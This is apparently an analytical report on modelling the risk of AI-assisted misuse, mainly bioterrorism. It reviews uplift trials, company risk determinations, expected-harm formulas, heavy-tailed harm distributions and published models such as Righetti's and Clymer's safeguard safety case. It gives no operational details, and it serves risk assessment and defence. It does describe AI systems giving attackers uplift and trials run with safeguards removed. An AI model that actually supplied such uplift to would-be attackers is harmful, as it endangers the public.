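Hong and colleagues had not registered the 22-step comparison as an outcome. They had a good reason to add it, since so few people finished, but researchers who choose a measure after seeing some of the results have more freedom to find an effect. The choice of measure can change which group comes out ahead. In virus production, the AI group was slightly behind on the registered milestone but ahead at every step defined later, including one that used the same measurement with a threshold one-fifth as high.

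#### The pooled estimate

In another analysis added afterwards, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model that allowed for differences between tasks and in participants' skill. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and put the probability of any improvement at about 86%.

This is the trial's most useful number for a risk model because it estimates the size of the effect, with a range. The upper end of the range is evidence against very large gains, at least for novices using models from mid-2025. But the estimate applies to one task, and an attack requires many. If three independent tasks each became 1.42 times as likely to succeed, success on all three would become 2.9 times as likely, or 18 times as likely at the upper end of the range.

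The model's estimate for completing all three core tasks was only 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35, whereas multiplying 1.42 across the three tasks gives about 2.9. The two figures probably differ because the same capable people tended to succeed at several tasks and the gain varied between tasks. An analyst who put 1.42 into every step of a long fault tree would get a far larger effect than the trial supports.

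### Does "further along" mean "more dangerous"?

Hong and colleagues suggest that people who reach later steps may be more likely to finish eventually. This inference is crucial for misuse because an unfinished biological weapon usually harms nobody. A novice who completes 21 of 22 laboratory steps and then gives up is still at S = 0, whereas the criminal in the extortion example had already done some damage by the halfway point.

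Whether partial help from AI leads more people to succeed depends on what stops them at the last step. Suppose that 30 of 100 people reach that step without AI and 45 of 100 reach it with AI. If each of them then has a 20% chance each month of passing it, about 15 people will have succeeded after three months without AI and about 22 with it. If none of them can pass the last step, no one succeeds in either group.

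An intermediate case is also possible, where the 15 extra people are less able than the 30 who would have got there anyway. If their monthly chance of success is only 5%, they add about two successes in three months instead of seven.

The trial provides some evidence on this. The table shows how many of the people who reached a task's milestone went on to complete the task. It omits virus production because people could complete that task without reaching the milestone.

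| Task | Internet group | AI group |
|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 42 of 49 (86%) | 53 of 58 (91%) |
| DNA assembly | 14 of 18 (78%) | 12 of 22 (55%) |
| Measurement | 5 of 7 (71%) | 8 of 14 (57%) |

In cell culture, most people who got far finished, and those with AI finished sooner, so more time would probably have helped. In DNA assembly, more people reached the milestone with AI than without it, but fewer finished. The numbers are small enough for this to be chance. But the result would also fit if the models were good at getting people started and poor at the detailed design work the task required, or if they helped weaker participants reach a point where they got stuck.

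The measurement task is harder to interpret because it opened only in session 23 of 39. Some people may have run out of time.

The trial can't show how much AI would help in a real attack, because it left out some of the likely barriers. Participants didn't have to acquire materials, set up a laboratory or combine the separate tasks into one project. Faster progress through the other steps adds little danger if one of these stops most novices, but it matters much more if a group can already manage them, as a small team with some money and training might. The trial didn't include such a team. Skilled people might gain more from AI because they can recognise its mistakes, or less because they need less help.

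The models have also improved a great deal since mid-2025, and people have more practice using them. In the trial, neither heavier use of AI nor uploading more images predicted success at cell culture, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Hong and colleagues caution against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

### Larger gains on computer-based tasks

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect with models from about the same period. Participants worked only on computers. They were given eight sets of biology problems relevant to biosecurity and had up to 13 hours for the longest ones.

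The study had two parts. In the first, ten people without a science or engineering background answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between having AI and having only the internet. In the second, another 47 people with technical backgrounds who could program mostly did one longer task each, with or without AI. The first part compares each person's results with and without AI, which removes differences in ability, but it relies on only ten people.

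People with AI did better on seven of the eight sets. On a test of practical virology, they averaged 27.7%, compared with 5.1% for people without AI and 22.2% for experts who had only the internet. On a test about human pathogens, they averaged 41.3%, compared with 10.4% for people without AI and 31.0% for the experts.

Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate overall (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly 3.5 times, which is still a large gain. For comparison, the completion rates for cell culture, the strongest result in the Active Site trial, give an odds ratio of about 1.8.

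The difference is probably mainly because a model can answer a question by itself but can't handle a pipette. Copying a correct answer from a chatbot raises a person's score whether or not they understand it. On many of the problem sets, the models alone scored higher than the people using them. In one molecular biology test, the models alone scored 49.2%, compared with 25.3% for novices using them. The study therefore measures both what the models know and how much of that knowledge novices manage to extract.

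In a laboratory, the person also has to carry out the advice, notice when something has gone wrong, and describe the problem well enough to get useful help. They can lose some of the benefit at each step.

The one problem set where AI brought no gain supports this explanation. Everyone working on it received the scientific paper that the task depended on, and people with AI scored 53.4%, slightly below the 58.2% of those without it. On the other sets, much of AI's contribution may have been finding and explaining information. Zhang and colleagues accidentally left out part of the instructions for the set without a gain, so its result is weak evidence on its own.

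Some of the scoring was graded too. For questions with several correct options, the score was the number of options a participant would have to add or remove to get the right set. People with AI were closer to the correct answer at every checkpoint by this measure as well, so the gain did not depend on the all-or-nothing scoring.

In a fault tree, these results apply to the steps where an attacker needs knowledge or a design, and the Active Site results apply to the steps that require physical work. Using the odds ratio of 4.16 for every step would overstate AI's effect, while using the laboratory result for every step would probably understate its effect on planning.

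### From early studies to company trials

Two studies from 2024 established a way to grade written plans. At RAND, Mouton, Lucas and Guest found no significant difference between the attack plans of teams with AI and those of teams with only the internet. OpenAI recruited 50 biology experts and 50 students and gave GPT-4 to some in each group. Access to GPT-4 raised the experts' accuracy by an average of 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. Both studies tested models far weaker than today's.

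Anthropic has since run most of the known company trials. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes one in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric covering the key steps. The institute found no such trials at the six other developers it checked, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

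Anthropic also ran a small laboratory study. According to its *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), the study showed no evidence of uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, including people with only internet access. When nearly everyone succeeds, AI has little room to improve the result. Active Site had the opposite problem, but a yes-or-no endpoint is as uninformative near 95% as it is near 5%.

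#### Counting critical failures

Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's safety tests, describes two further trials, one in which participants wrote a virology protocol and another in which they planned a catastrophic biological scenario. Biologists with PhDs scored 64% of the available marks with AI and 37% with the internet alone, a significant difference.

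Graders also counted critical failures, which are mistakes serious enough to make a protocol fail. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of that part of the card, protocols written with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for those written with the earlier Opus 4.6. Nobody produced a complete protocol.

Counting critical failures is better than adding up marks, because a plan can earn most of the marks and still contain one fatal mistake. But a small fall in the average number of critical failures can accompany a large rise in the chance that a plan has none. The average was 6.6 with the older model and 4.3 with the newer one, a fall of about a third. If the failures occurred independently and at random, the chance of a plan having none would rise tenfold, from e^(−6.6), or 0.14%, to e^(−4.3), or 1.4%. A trial with a few dozen plans would probably contain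 no such plan with either model.

Real mistakes tend to occur together, so the tenfold figure is only an illustration. An attacker could also find and correct some mistakes, so a plan with two is more worrying than a plan with seven, even though both would fail as written.

Graders considered both how much the model had helped with each scenario plan and how likely the plan was to succeed. They found no plan that was both greatly helped by the model and likely to succeed. Keeping the two scales separate is sensible because a plan is poor evidence that AI made an attack possible if it would fail despite a great deal of help, or would have succeeded without any.

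#### From graded scores to a company's decision

With Mythos Preview, Anthropic began putting less emphasis on ruling dangerous capabilities in or out and more on assessing overall risk. It still has to decide whether a model crosses each threshold. *CB Threat Models*, another part of the same online summary, reports that Mythos Preview probably crossed the threshold for helping people with basic technical training make known weapons, but that Anthropic considered the catastrophic risk "very low but not negligible" with its safeguards in place.

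It has become harder to judge whether models cross the threshold for novel weapons. Anthropic concluded that the later Mythos 5 did not, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. For a related model, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes the possible uplift to a malicious actor as capabilities "they could not find anywhere else". If the attacker already has everything else they need, that is close to decisive uplift.

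Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report covers the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The report applies the newer novel-weapons threshold, which concerns whether a model can replace a scarce specialist. Graded plans don't test this directly. A model could halve the number of critical failures in a team's plan and still leave the team needing a specialist to correct the rest.

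The same Risk Report links a score to a conclusion more clearly when it discusses the automation of AI research. As Mowshowitz describes it, Anthropic measured what share of past internal research problems a model could correctly diagnose. Its most capable internal model reached 62.8%, and Anthropic thinks that about 85% would indicate a model able to replace its research staff. Even readers who dispute the 85% can see how far the model is from it and how fast the score is rising. A similar threshold for weapons trials, such as the number of critical failures an expert team could be expected to repair, would make it easier to check Anthropic's judgement about novel weapons.

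Small samples are another problem. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that Anthropic's conclusion about that model rests mostly on human evaluations. These may have involved fewer than ten experts, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. With so few experts, one unusually strict or lenient grader could change the result. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic again judged that the model did not cross the novel-weapons threshold, "with some uncertainty", and released it with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5.

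## Calculating expected harm from graded outcomes

Trials can estimate how much AI raises an attacker's chance of passing a step. To estimate how much harm this adds, an analyst also needs an amount of harm for each severity level. Multiplying each amount by the probability of its level and adding the results gives the expected harm, the average harm per attempt over a very large number of attempts.

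### Two formulas for the same quantity

Let h(k) be the average harm done by an outcome at level k, with h(0) = 0. The direct formula multiplies each level's harm by its probability:

Expected harm = Σ h(k) × P(S = k), summed over k = 1, 2, …, m

The probability of exactly level k is the difference between two exceedance probabilities, so this equals

Σ h(k) × [P(S ≥ k) − P(S ≥ k + 1)]

Each exceedance probability above the first now appears in two terms. For example, the level 2 term multiplies P(S ≥ 2) by h(2), and the level 1 term multiplies it by −h(1). Collecting the terms gives the second formula:

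Expected harm = Σ [h(k) − h(k − 1)] × P(S ≥ k)

This multiplies the chance of reaching each level by the harm that level adds over the one below, then sums the results. An attack that ends at level 3 counts towards the terms for levels 1, 2 and 3, and its contributions add up to h(3).

In *Pandemic risk*, Fan, Jamison and Summers (2017) use both approaches for influenza. They define the expected annual loss as a sum over severities of loss times probability, but calculate the expected severity as the area under an exceedance curve. The second formula gives that area when there are infinitely many narrow levels.

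In the extortion example, suppose the company loses $1 million at level 1, $50 million at level 2 and $2 billion at level 3.

| Level | Loss | P(S = k) | Loss × P(S = k) | Extra loss | P(S ≥ k) | Extra loss × P(S ≥ k) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 million | 0.07 | $0.07 million | $1 million | 0.10 | $0.10 million |
| 2 | $50 million | 0.024 | $1.20 million | $49 million | 0.03 | $1.47 million |
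| 3 | $2 billion | 0.006 | $12.00 million | $1.95 billion | 0.006 | $11.70 million |
| Total | | | $13.27 million | | | $13.27 million |

The expected loss is $13.27 million per attempt. Level 3 accounts for about 90% of it, although only 6% of break-ins get that far.

The first formula is better for finding which outcomes contribute most to expected harm, and the second is better for calculating how a change in probability affects it. Lowering P(S ≥ 3) by 0.001, with the other exceedance probabilities unchanged, reduces expected harm by $1.95 million per attempt. The same reduction in P(S ≥ 2) lowers it by $49,000, and in P(S ≥ 1) by $1,000.

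### What a fixed damage figure misses

A binary model of the same attack would have one probability of success and one figure for damage. If success means gaining access, the average damage per success is $13.27 million / 0.10 = $132.7 million. The binary model then gives the correct expected loss, but only while the mix of outcomes stays the same.

Now suppose that AI helps the attackers disrupt the company's recovery, doubling the chance that it fails from 0.20 to 0.40. The probability of a successful attack is still 0.10, so the binary model still gives $13.27 million. But P(S ≥ 3) has risen from 0.006 to 0.012, and the true figure is

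(0.07 × $1 million) + (0.018 × $50 million) + (0.012 × $2 billion) = $24.97 million

This is an increase of 88%. If AI had instead doubled the chance of access, the expected loss would have risen to $26.54 million, and the binary model would have captured the whole increase. The two kinds of help are about equally harmful, but only the higher chance of access changes the binary model's result.

A fixed figure can also exaggerate harm. Suppose AI raises the chance of access from 0.10 to 0.15, but all the additional break-ins are by novices who get no further. The expected loss rises by only 0.05 × $1 million = $50,000. In the binary model, each additional break-in counts as a loss of $132.7 million, so the estimated increase is $6.6 million, about 130 times too much.

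The analyst could correct the damage figure each time, to $249.7 million in the recovery example, but would need the probability of each level to calculate the new average. An analyst who has those probabilities no longer needs the binary model.

### Averages within a level

The formulas are exact only if h(k) is the mean harm of the outcomes at level k. When a level covers a wide range, the mean depends heavily on how outcomes are spread within it. Level 4 of the six-level scale runs from 40,000 to 3.5 million deaths. The table shows three possible values of h(4) and the expected deaths per year for each, assuming a 1 in 1,000 annual chance of a level 4 outcome.

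| Value used for level 4 | Deaths | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| The floor | 40,000 | 40 |
| The geometric midpoint, √(40,000 × 3.5 million) | 374,000 | 374 |
| The mean under a log-uniform spread | 774,000 | 774 |

A log-uniform spread means each doubling of the death toll is equally likely, so an outcome between 50,000 and 100,000 deaths is as likely as one between 1 million and 2 million. The mean for a band from *a* to *b* is then (b − a) / ln(b / a). The geometric midpoint, a natural choice for a scale whose levels grow by multiplication, is the median of this spread. Here it is less than half the mean, because the outcomes above it exceed it by much more than the outcomes below fall short.

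Using the floor of every level gives a minimum for the expected harm. If a model's minimum exceeds a limit, its expected harm does too, however the outcomes are spread within each level. Using the ceilings gives a maximum, but for level 4 the maximum is more than 87 times the minimum. Splitting level 4 at 374,000 deaths would create two bands, each with a ceiling about nine times its floor.

AI can also change the average harm within a level. If it raised the average death toll of a level 4 attack from 100,000 to 1 million, the expected deaths from level 4 would rise tenfold even if every exceedance probability stayed the same. Analysts should therefore estimate h(k) separately with and without AI, at least for the levels that contribute most to expected harm.

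### Heavy tails and the top level

The worst level usually has no ceiling, so its mean depends on how quickly the probability falls as harm increases. Researchers who study disasters often describe this with a power law:

P(X ≥ x) is proportional to x^(−a)

Here X is the harm, and a smaller exponent *a* means a heavier tail, so extreme outcomes are more likely. If *a* is greater than 1, the mean of all outcomes above a floor is a / (a − 1) times the floor. If *a* is 1 or less, the mean is infinite unless something limits the harm.

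#### Terrorist attacks

Clauset, Young and Gleditsch (2007), in *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events*, analysed 9,101 deadly attacks since 1968. The average attack killed about four people and the deadliest killed 2,749. Among attacks with at least 12 deaths, they found a power law equivalent to *a* = 1.38. The mean death toll of attacks at or above any floor in that range is then 3.6 times the floor. If the top level started at 1,000 deaths, its mean would be about 3,600. Attacks with at least 10,000 deaths would make up 4% of the attacks in that level but 42% of the deaths.

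Even with this much data, the probability of extreme attacks is uncertain. In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, Clauset and Woodard (2012) used a database of 13,274 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2007. They estimated an 11–35% chance of at least one attack as large as 11 September 2001 in that period, and concluded that the attack was not an outlier. According to Paddock's introduction to the discussion, *Editorial* (2013), other statisticians questioned how Clauset and Woodard had modelled extreme events and whether attacks are independent. The estimate spans a factor of three despite decades of records, and AI-assisted mass-casualty attacks have no comparable record.

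#### Epidemics

Epidemics have a heavier tail. Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, collected data on 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than 1,000 people. The median death toll was 76,000 and the mean was 4.9 million. Their estimate for the largest epidemics corresponds to *a* = 0.62, so the mean would be infinite if death tolls had no upper limit. Using the world's population as the limit, they estimated a mean of about 7 million, well above the average of the recorded epidemics.

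One reason for such heavy tails is that contagion multiplies. Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, points out that an epidemic's growth rate can have a thin tail while its death toll has a very heavy one. For example, if a toll that starts at one death is equally likely to double every period or quadruple every period, after ten periods it will be either 1,024 or about 1.05 million, with a mean of about 525,000. An analyst who used the average factor and assumed that the toll tripled every period would get only about 59,000.

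Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, disputes that the mean is infinite. He showed that a log-normal distribution, which has a finite mean, fits the same 72 epidemics equally well. A power law was an adequate substitute only for the 21 largest, and its exponent kept changing with the minimum size he chose. This is a good reason not to treat the power law as established, but it does not make the average of past epidemics reliable. The mean of Corral's fitted distribution works out at about 25 million deaths, and more than half of that comes from epidemics that would kill more people than the world contains. Excluding those still leaves a mean of about 11 million, more than twice the historical average.

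Fan and colleagues chose a less extreme curve for influenza, with a tail equivalent to *a* = 1.33 and a finite mean. They estimated 720,000 expected deaths a year, mostly from rare, severe pandemics.

#### Where the top level should start

The choice of tail matters much less if the top level starts near the maximum possible harm. The table compares the two exponents for a top level that starts at 40,000 deaths (if the six-level scale ended at level 4) and one that starts at 500 million (the full scale). It counts any outcome above 8 billion deaths as 8 billion.

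| Start of the top level | Mean with *a* = 1.38 | Mean with *a* = 0.62 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 deaths | 144,000 | 10.8 million | 75 |
| 500 million deaths | 1.4 billion | 3.0 billion | 2.2 |

Adding higher levels replaces a hidden assumption about an average with an explicit estimate of the chance of reaching those levels, which other people can see and dispute. The estimate is still uncertain. Setting a maximum has a similar benefit if the analyst states what the maximum is. *Assessing Risk Acceptability and Tolerability in Italian Tunnels* describes a model with *a* = 1 that caps the number of deaths at a chosen maximum, which keeps the expected number finite.

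It is unclear which tail best suits AI misuse. The terrorism figures mostly reflect weapons whose effects don't spread, so they are probably a poor guide to an attack with a contagious pathogen. The epidemic figures describe how bad outbreaks become once they are large, but most of those outbreaks were natural. An analyst should try both tails and report whether the choice changes the decision.

### Why medians don't multiply

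Expected annual harm is often the product of several uncertain factors, such as the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage per success. If the factors are independent, the mean of the product is the product of the means, but the same is not generally true of medians.

For example, suppose the number of attempts a year is equally likely to be 10, 20 or 120, 10% of attempts succeed, and the damage per success is equally likely to be $1 million, $2 million or $12 million. The number of attempts has a median of 20 and a mean of 50, and the damage per success has a median of $2 million and a mean of $5 million.

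Product of the medians: 20 × 0.10 × $2 million = $4 million

Product of the means: 50 × 0.10 × $5 million = $25 million

Working through all nine combinations confirms that the mean is $25 million. The median is $12 million, so multiplying the medians gives neither the mean nor the median. Multiplying the means also gives the wrong mean if the factors are correlated. For example, expected harm would be about $50 million if the years with the most attempts also had the most damaging attacks.

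Experts' best guesses create a similar problem. In their report on cyber risks, Murray and colleagues cite evidence that experts tend to give the mode, the value they consider most likely, and call it "statistically unsound" to combine modes directly. They therefore also ask for the lowest and highest plausible values, and fit a distribution to all three. For quantities such as the number of attackers, they use the PERT distribution, whose mean is

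(minimum + 4 × mode + maximum) / 6

With a minimum of 10, a mode of 20 and a maximum of 200, the mean is about 48, more than twice the best guess.

#### Carrying uncertainty through with simulation

Monte Carlo simulation combines whole distributions instead of single figures. A computer draws a value for each factor, calculates the harm those values imply, and repeats this thousands of times. The average of the results estimates the mean harm, and their spread shows how uncertain that estimate is. Murray and colleagues take all the values for each run from one expert, because an expert who gives a high estimate for one factor may do the same for others, and mixing experts within a run would lose that connection.

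In one model of ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses, more than three-quarters of the simulated values in the human experts' distribution for total risk were below the mean. Someone shown only a typical value would have seen a much smaller risk than the mean.

The mean also depends on how wide a range the experts give. Murray and colleagues used language models as simulated experts for most of their nine scenarios, and in two of the nine, expected harm was lower with AI than without it. They attribute this partly to the simulated experts, which predicted that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly to the simulated ranges, which were narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's. Cutting off the upper end of a skewed range lowers its mean even if the best guess stays the same, so expected harm can fall because of how people or models express uncertainty.

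The simulation is also limited because it varies only what the experts are unsure of, as Murray and colleagues explain in their methodology paper. Each run produces an average annual harm, not the harm in a particular year. A result of "5% above $1 billion" would mean a 5% chance that the long-run average annual harm exceeds $1 billion. To estimate the chance of harm above $1 billion next year, the analyst needs a second loop that simulates individual attacks for each set of values. Murray and colleagues list this as a possible extension.

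They also warn that their method probably underestimates risk when harm has a heavy tail, and recommend modelling the tail separately. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) describes one way to do this, in which most runs draw from an ordinary distribution and a small fraction draw from a heavy-tailed one. Modellers still have to use judgement to set the size of that fraction, but their choice is visible and easy to vary.

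### What an exceedance curve adds to the mean

Suppose that criminals make 20 independent extortion attempts a year against an industry. The expected annual loss is 20 × $13.27 million = $265 million, but hardly any year would have a loss close to that. In 89% of years no attack reaches level 3, and losses average about $26 million. In the other 11%, the industry loses at least $2 billion. A company or government that budgeted for the mean would have too much money in most years and far too little in years when an attack reached level 3.

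An exceedance curve shows both kinds of year. The table gives the chance that the worst attack of the year reaches each level, before and after AI doubles the chance of failed recovery.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 or worse | 88% | 88% |
| Level 2 or worse | 46% | 46% |
| Level 3 | 11% | 21% |
| Expected annual loss | $265 million | $499 million |

The expected loss has almost doubled, and the exceedance probabilities show that the whole increase comes from level 3. Analysts of natural disasters routinely report both measures. León, Ordaz and colleagues (2022), in *Risk caused by the propagation of earthquake losses through the economy*, estimated that earthquakes cause an average of $302 million a year in direct damage to Chile's non-residential buildings. They put the loss with a 250-year return period, which is equalled or exceeded once every 250 years on average, at about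 $5 billion, almost 17 times the annual average.

Perrier also discusses two measures that summarise the upper end of a curve. Value at risk is the loss that outcomes will not exceed at a chosen probability, such as 99%. Expected shortfall is the average loss in the remaining worst cases. For one extortion attempt before AI, the 99% value at risk is $50 million and the expected shortfall is $1.22 billion. If a level 3 attack cost $20 billion instead of $2 billion, the value at risk would still be $50 million, but the expected shortfall would rise to about $12 billion. Expected shortfall is therefore more useful for catastrophic misuse, although, like the mean, it depends on the uncertain average loss at the top level.

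#### The case against relying on the mean

Taleb argues that when nearly all the information is in the tail, people should not base risk decisions on an expected average or a single estimate. Cirillo and Taleb give the example of the Netherlands, where engineers planned dykes using estimates of the highest sea levels, not the average. This is persuasive for defences that have to withstand the worst case. For a hospital network planning its backups, for instance, the longest an outage could last matters more than the average length.

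The mean also gives no extra weight to disasters, as Kaplan and Garrick objected. Paté-Cornell recommends expected utility for decision-makers who want that weight. This replaces h(k) in the formulas with a measure of how bad the decision-maker considers each level. Someone who regards a $2 billion loss as 100 times as bad as a $50 million loss, instead of 40 times, would count level 3 as $5 billion. The expected loss per attempt would then be equivalent to $31.27 million. Paté-Cornell advises keeping such preferences out of the risk estimate, which is easier if the analyst publishes the probability of each level and lets readers apply their own weights.

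#### In defence of the mean

The mean puts frequent small harms and rare large ones on the same scale. Fan and colleagues use it to compare outbreaks like the 2013–2016 Ebola epidemic, which killed about 11,300 people, with a severe influenza pandemic that might kill 2,500 times as many but is much less likely in any year. A government with a limited budget has to make such comparisons, and if it doesn't calculate expected harm, it will probably give more attention to whatever happened most recently.

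The mean also responds to the tail, unlike the median. The median loss from an extortion attempt is zero, and would stay at zero even if level 3 cost a trillion dollars. Much of Cirillo and Taleb's criticism is about taking a simple average of past events, which is likely to omit the worst possible ones, and their own analysis produces a corrected mean.

Finally, expected losses can be added across attacks, even related ones, but exceedance measures can't be combined so easily. For example, two independent threats might each have a 0.6% chance of causing a $2 billion loss and otherwise do no damage. The 99% value at risk is zero for each threat, but the chance that at least one occurs is about 1.2%, so the value at risk for the pair is $2 billion. An official who reviewed the threats separately by value at risk would find nothing to worry about, whereas their expected losses of $12 million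 each correctly add up to $24 million.

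## How published misuse models treat severity

Published estimates of AI misuse usually include at least one yes-or-no event, such as a successful attack, and assign an amount of harm to it. They differ in where they place that event and in whether AI can change the amount of harm as well as the event's probability.

### Lone attackers and epidemics

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates the risk that a "lone wolf" causes an epidemic with an engineered virus. A lone wolf is defined as one person, or a group of up to five, acting without direction from a terrorist organisation or a state. Righetti, a researcher at the AI governance organisation GovAI, multiplies six parameters, which he estimates separately for people with PhDs in laboratory biology, people with bachelor's degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM), and others.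 The arrows show how his estimates change for a future AI system that helps with both laboratory work and planning.

| Parameter | Biology PhDs | STEM graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: people with enough money to try | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| L: share who could make a known virus in a laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| O: share of those who would also overcome the practical obstacles | 67% | 26% | 26% |
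| R: people per million who would try in a given year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| E: chance that a release "takes off" | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| D: deaths if it does | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |

Righetti's summary table labels O as the share of people who would be caught or stopped, but he uses it as a success rate. He leaves it unchanged in the AI scenario because two effects roughly cancel out. AI would help with planning, but the people who got that far would no longer be so unusually capable.

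Most of the model is binary. A person either can or can't make the virus, and a release counts as taking off only if it kills more than 10,000 people within three years. The death toll is graded, with a 90% range of 100,000 to 10 million that Righetti based on natural epidemics.

In Righetti's estimates, AI raises the number of people who could carry out such an attack elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000. The annual probability of an epidemic rises only sevenfold, from 0.15% to about 1%, because most of the newly capable people belong to groups that are less likely to try. Expected deaths also rise sevenfold, from 2,000 to 14,000 a year.

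The AI scenario assumes that a randomised trial finds a gain of 10 percentage points in the share of STEM graduates who can make an influenza virus within three months. The Active Site trial, which had a similar but shorter design, found no such gain on its core tasks with models from mid-2025. Today's models are much stronger, so that result doesn't settle whether AI now provides the assumed gain.

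#### Why the headline figures are not simple products

Multiplying the baseline figures in the table gives a 0.16% annual chance of an epidemic, close to Righetti's 0.15%. But 0.15% of 2.5 million is 3,750 deaths a year, nearly twice his figure of 2,000. His figure for deaths with AI is also too low, since 1.05% of 2.5 million is about 26,000 a year and he gives 14,000.

Most of the gap arises because Righetti ran 100,000 Monte Carlo simulations and reported the median result. He mostly used lognormal distributions, whose long upper tails raise the mean above the median. A lognormal distribution with 90% of its values between 100,000 and 10 million has a median of 1 million and a mean of about 2.7 million. The 2.5 million is therefore close to the mean death toll, while the median result reflects a more typical toll of about 1 million, and 0.15% of 1 million is 1,500.

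Righetti calls the medians "expected deaths", but expected harm is a mean. His 90% range without AI is 146 to 35,000 deaths a year. If the results are roughly lognormal, their mean is about four times their median, or 8,000 deaths a year without AI and 58,000 with it. AI would then add about 50,000 expected deaths a year instead of 12,000.

He values the 12,000 additional deaths at about $100 billion and concludes that the scenario meets OpenAI's definition of severe harm. But the $100 billion is an annual average, while OpenAI's definition describes the size of an outcome. Any epidemic in the model would meet that definition by killing at least 10,000 people. The annual average, whether $100 billion or $400 billion, is relevant to how much to spend on prevention, but not to whether the outcome is severe.

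#### When AI also makes the virus deadlier

In a second scenario, AI or another tool also helps attackers identify a more dangerous virus. Righetti keeps the earlier changes but raises E from 20% to 30% and D from 2.5 million to 10 million, with a range up to 100 million. The result is 52,000 deaths a year, 50,000 more than the baseline.

The annual probability of an epidemic rises only from 1.05% to 1.3%. If the death toll per epidemic had stayed the same, that increase would have raised the total from 14,000 to about 17,000 deaths a year. Most of the extra harm comes from severity, so someone who looked only at the probability of an epidemic would think the second scenario was barely worse than the first.

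#### What the model leaves out

The model treats a release that kills 9,000 people as harmless, but this makes little difference to expected deaths. The figures in the table imply a 0.8% annual chance of an attack without AI and 5.7% with it, and the model treats 80% of those attacks as harmless. Even if each of these "harmless" attacks killed 10,000 people, they would add only about 65 expected deaths a year without AI and 450 with it, or roughly 3% of the total in each case.

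The cutoff matters much more to a regulator. The model can't be used to estimate the probability of a release that kills 5,000 people, a death toll a hundred times California's threshold for a catastrophe.

Righetti also excludes attacks with toxins or with bacteria such as anthrax, attacks on crops, accidental releases, and anything by larger groups or states. He argues that smaller biological attacks would have to become extremely common to do as much harm as epidemics. Most terrorist attacks with biological agents between 1970 and 2019 used anthrax, salmonella or ricin, and they killed nine people in total. Reaching 1,000 deaths a year would take ten attacks that each killed 100. He makes an exception for industrial-scale anthrax attacks, which could kill as many people as a pandemic, but considers them beyond a lone wolf. The exclusions are reasonable for a study of one threat, and he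 suggests treating his result as a lower bound on total biological risk.

The top of the range affects the average much more than the bottom does. Most of the sources Righetti compared imply an average of 1 million to 4.5 million deaths per epidemic. Without epidemics that kill more than 100 million people, the averages fall to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million.

Righetti also uses the same death toll for every group of attackers, although AI changes the mix of attackers. Biology PhDs account for about 74% of the attacks in the baseline but only 21% in the first AI scenario. If their epidemics killed 4 million people on average and everyone else's killed 1 million, the average toll would fall from 3.2 million to 1.6 million as less skilled attackers joined in. Expected deaths would then rise about 3.5-fold instead of sevenfold. He suggests that future work might vary the toll by type of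 attacker.

Six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) reviewed the model. Their median estimate of annual deaths rose from 2,000 in the baseline to 8,000 in the first AI scenario. The median for the experts alone rose from 5,000 to 7,000, a much smaller effect than Righetti estimated. All the reviewers had read his draft first, so their broad agreement with his baseline is weak support for it.

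### AI that only saves time

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, model novices with less than $30,000 who spend at least two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. The annual risk is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here *a* is the number of attempts a year, *D* is the expected damage per success, *f(t)* describes how much time attackers are willing to invest, and *p(t)* is the chance of success after investing time *t*. The integral is the average chance of success across all attackers. The uplift is the risk with the safeguarded AI system minus the risk with no AI.

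Suppose there are 10 attempts a year, each success kills 10,000 people, and AI without safeguards halves the time an attacker needs. Six months of work with AI then achieves as much as twelve months without it.

| Time invested | Share of attackers | Chance of success, no AI | Chance of success, AI without safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 60% | 0% | 0.1% |
| 6 months | 30% | 1% | 4% |
| 12 months | 10% | 4% | 8% |
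| Average | | 0.7% | 2.06% |

The expected deaths are 700 a year without AI (10 × 10,000 × 0.007) and 2,060 with it. If safeguards waste enough of the attackers' time to bring the number of deaths with AI down to 1,200, the uplift is 500 deaths a year.

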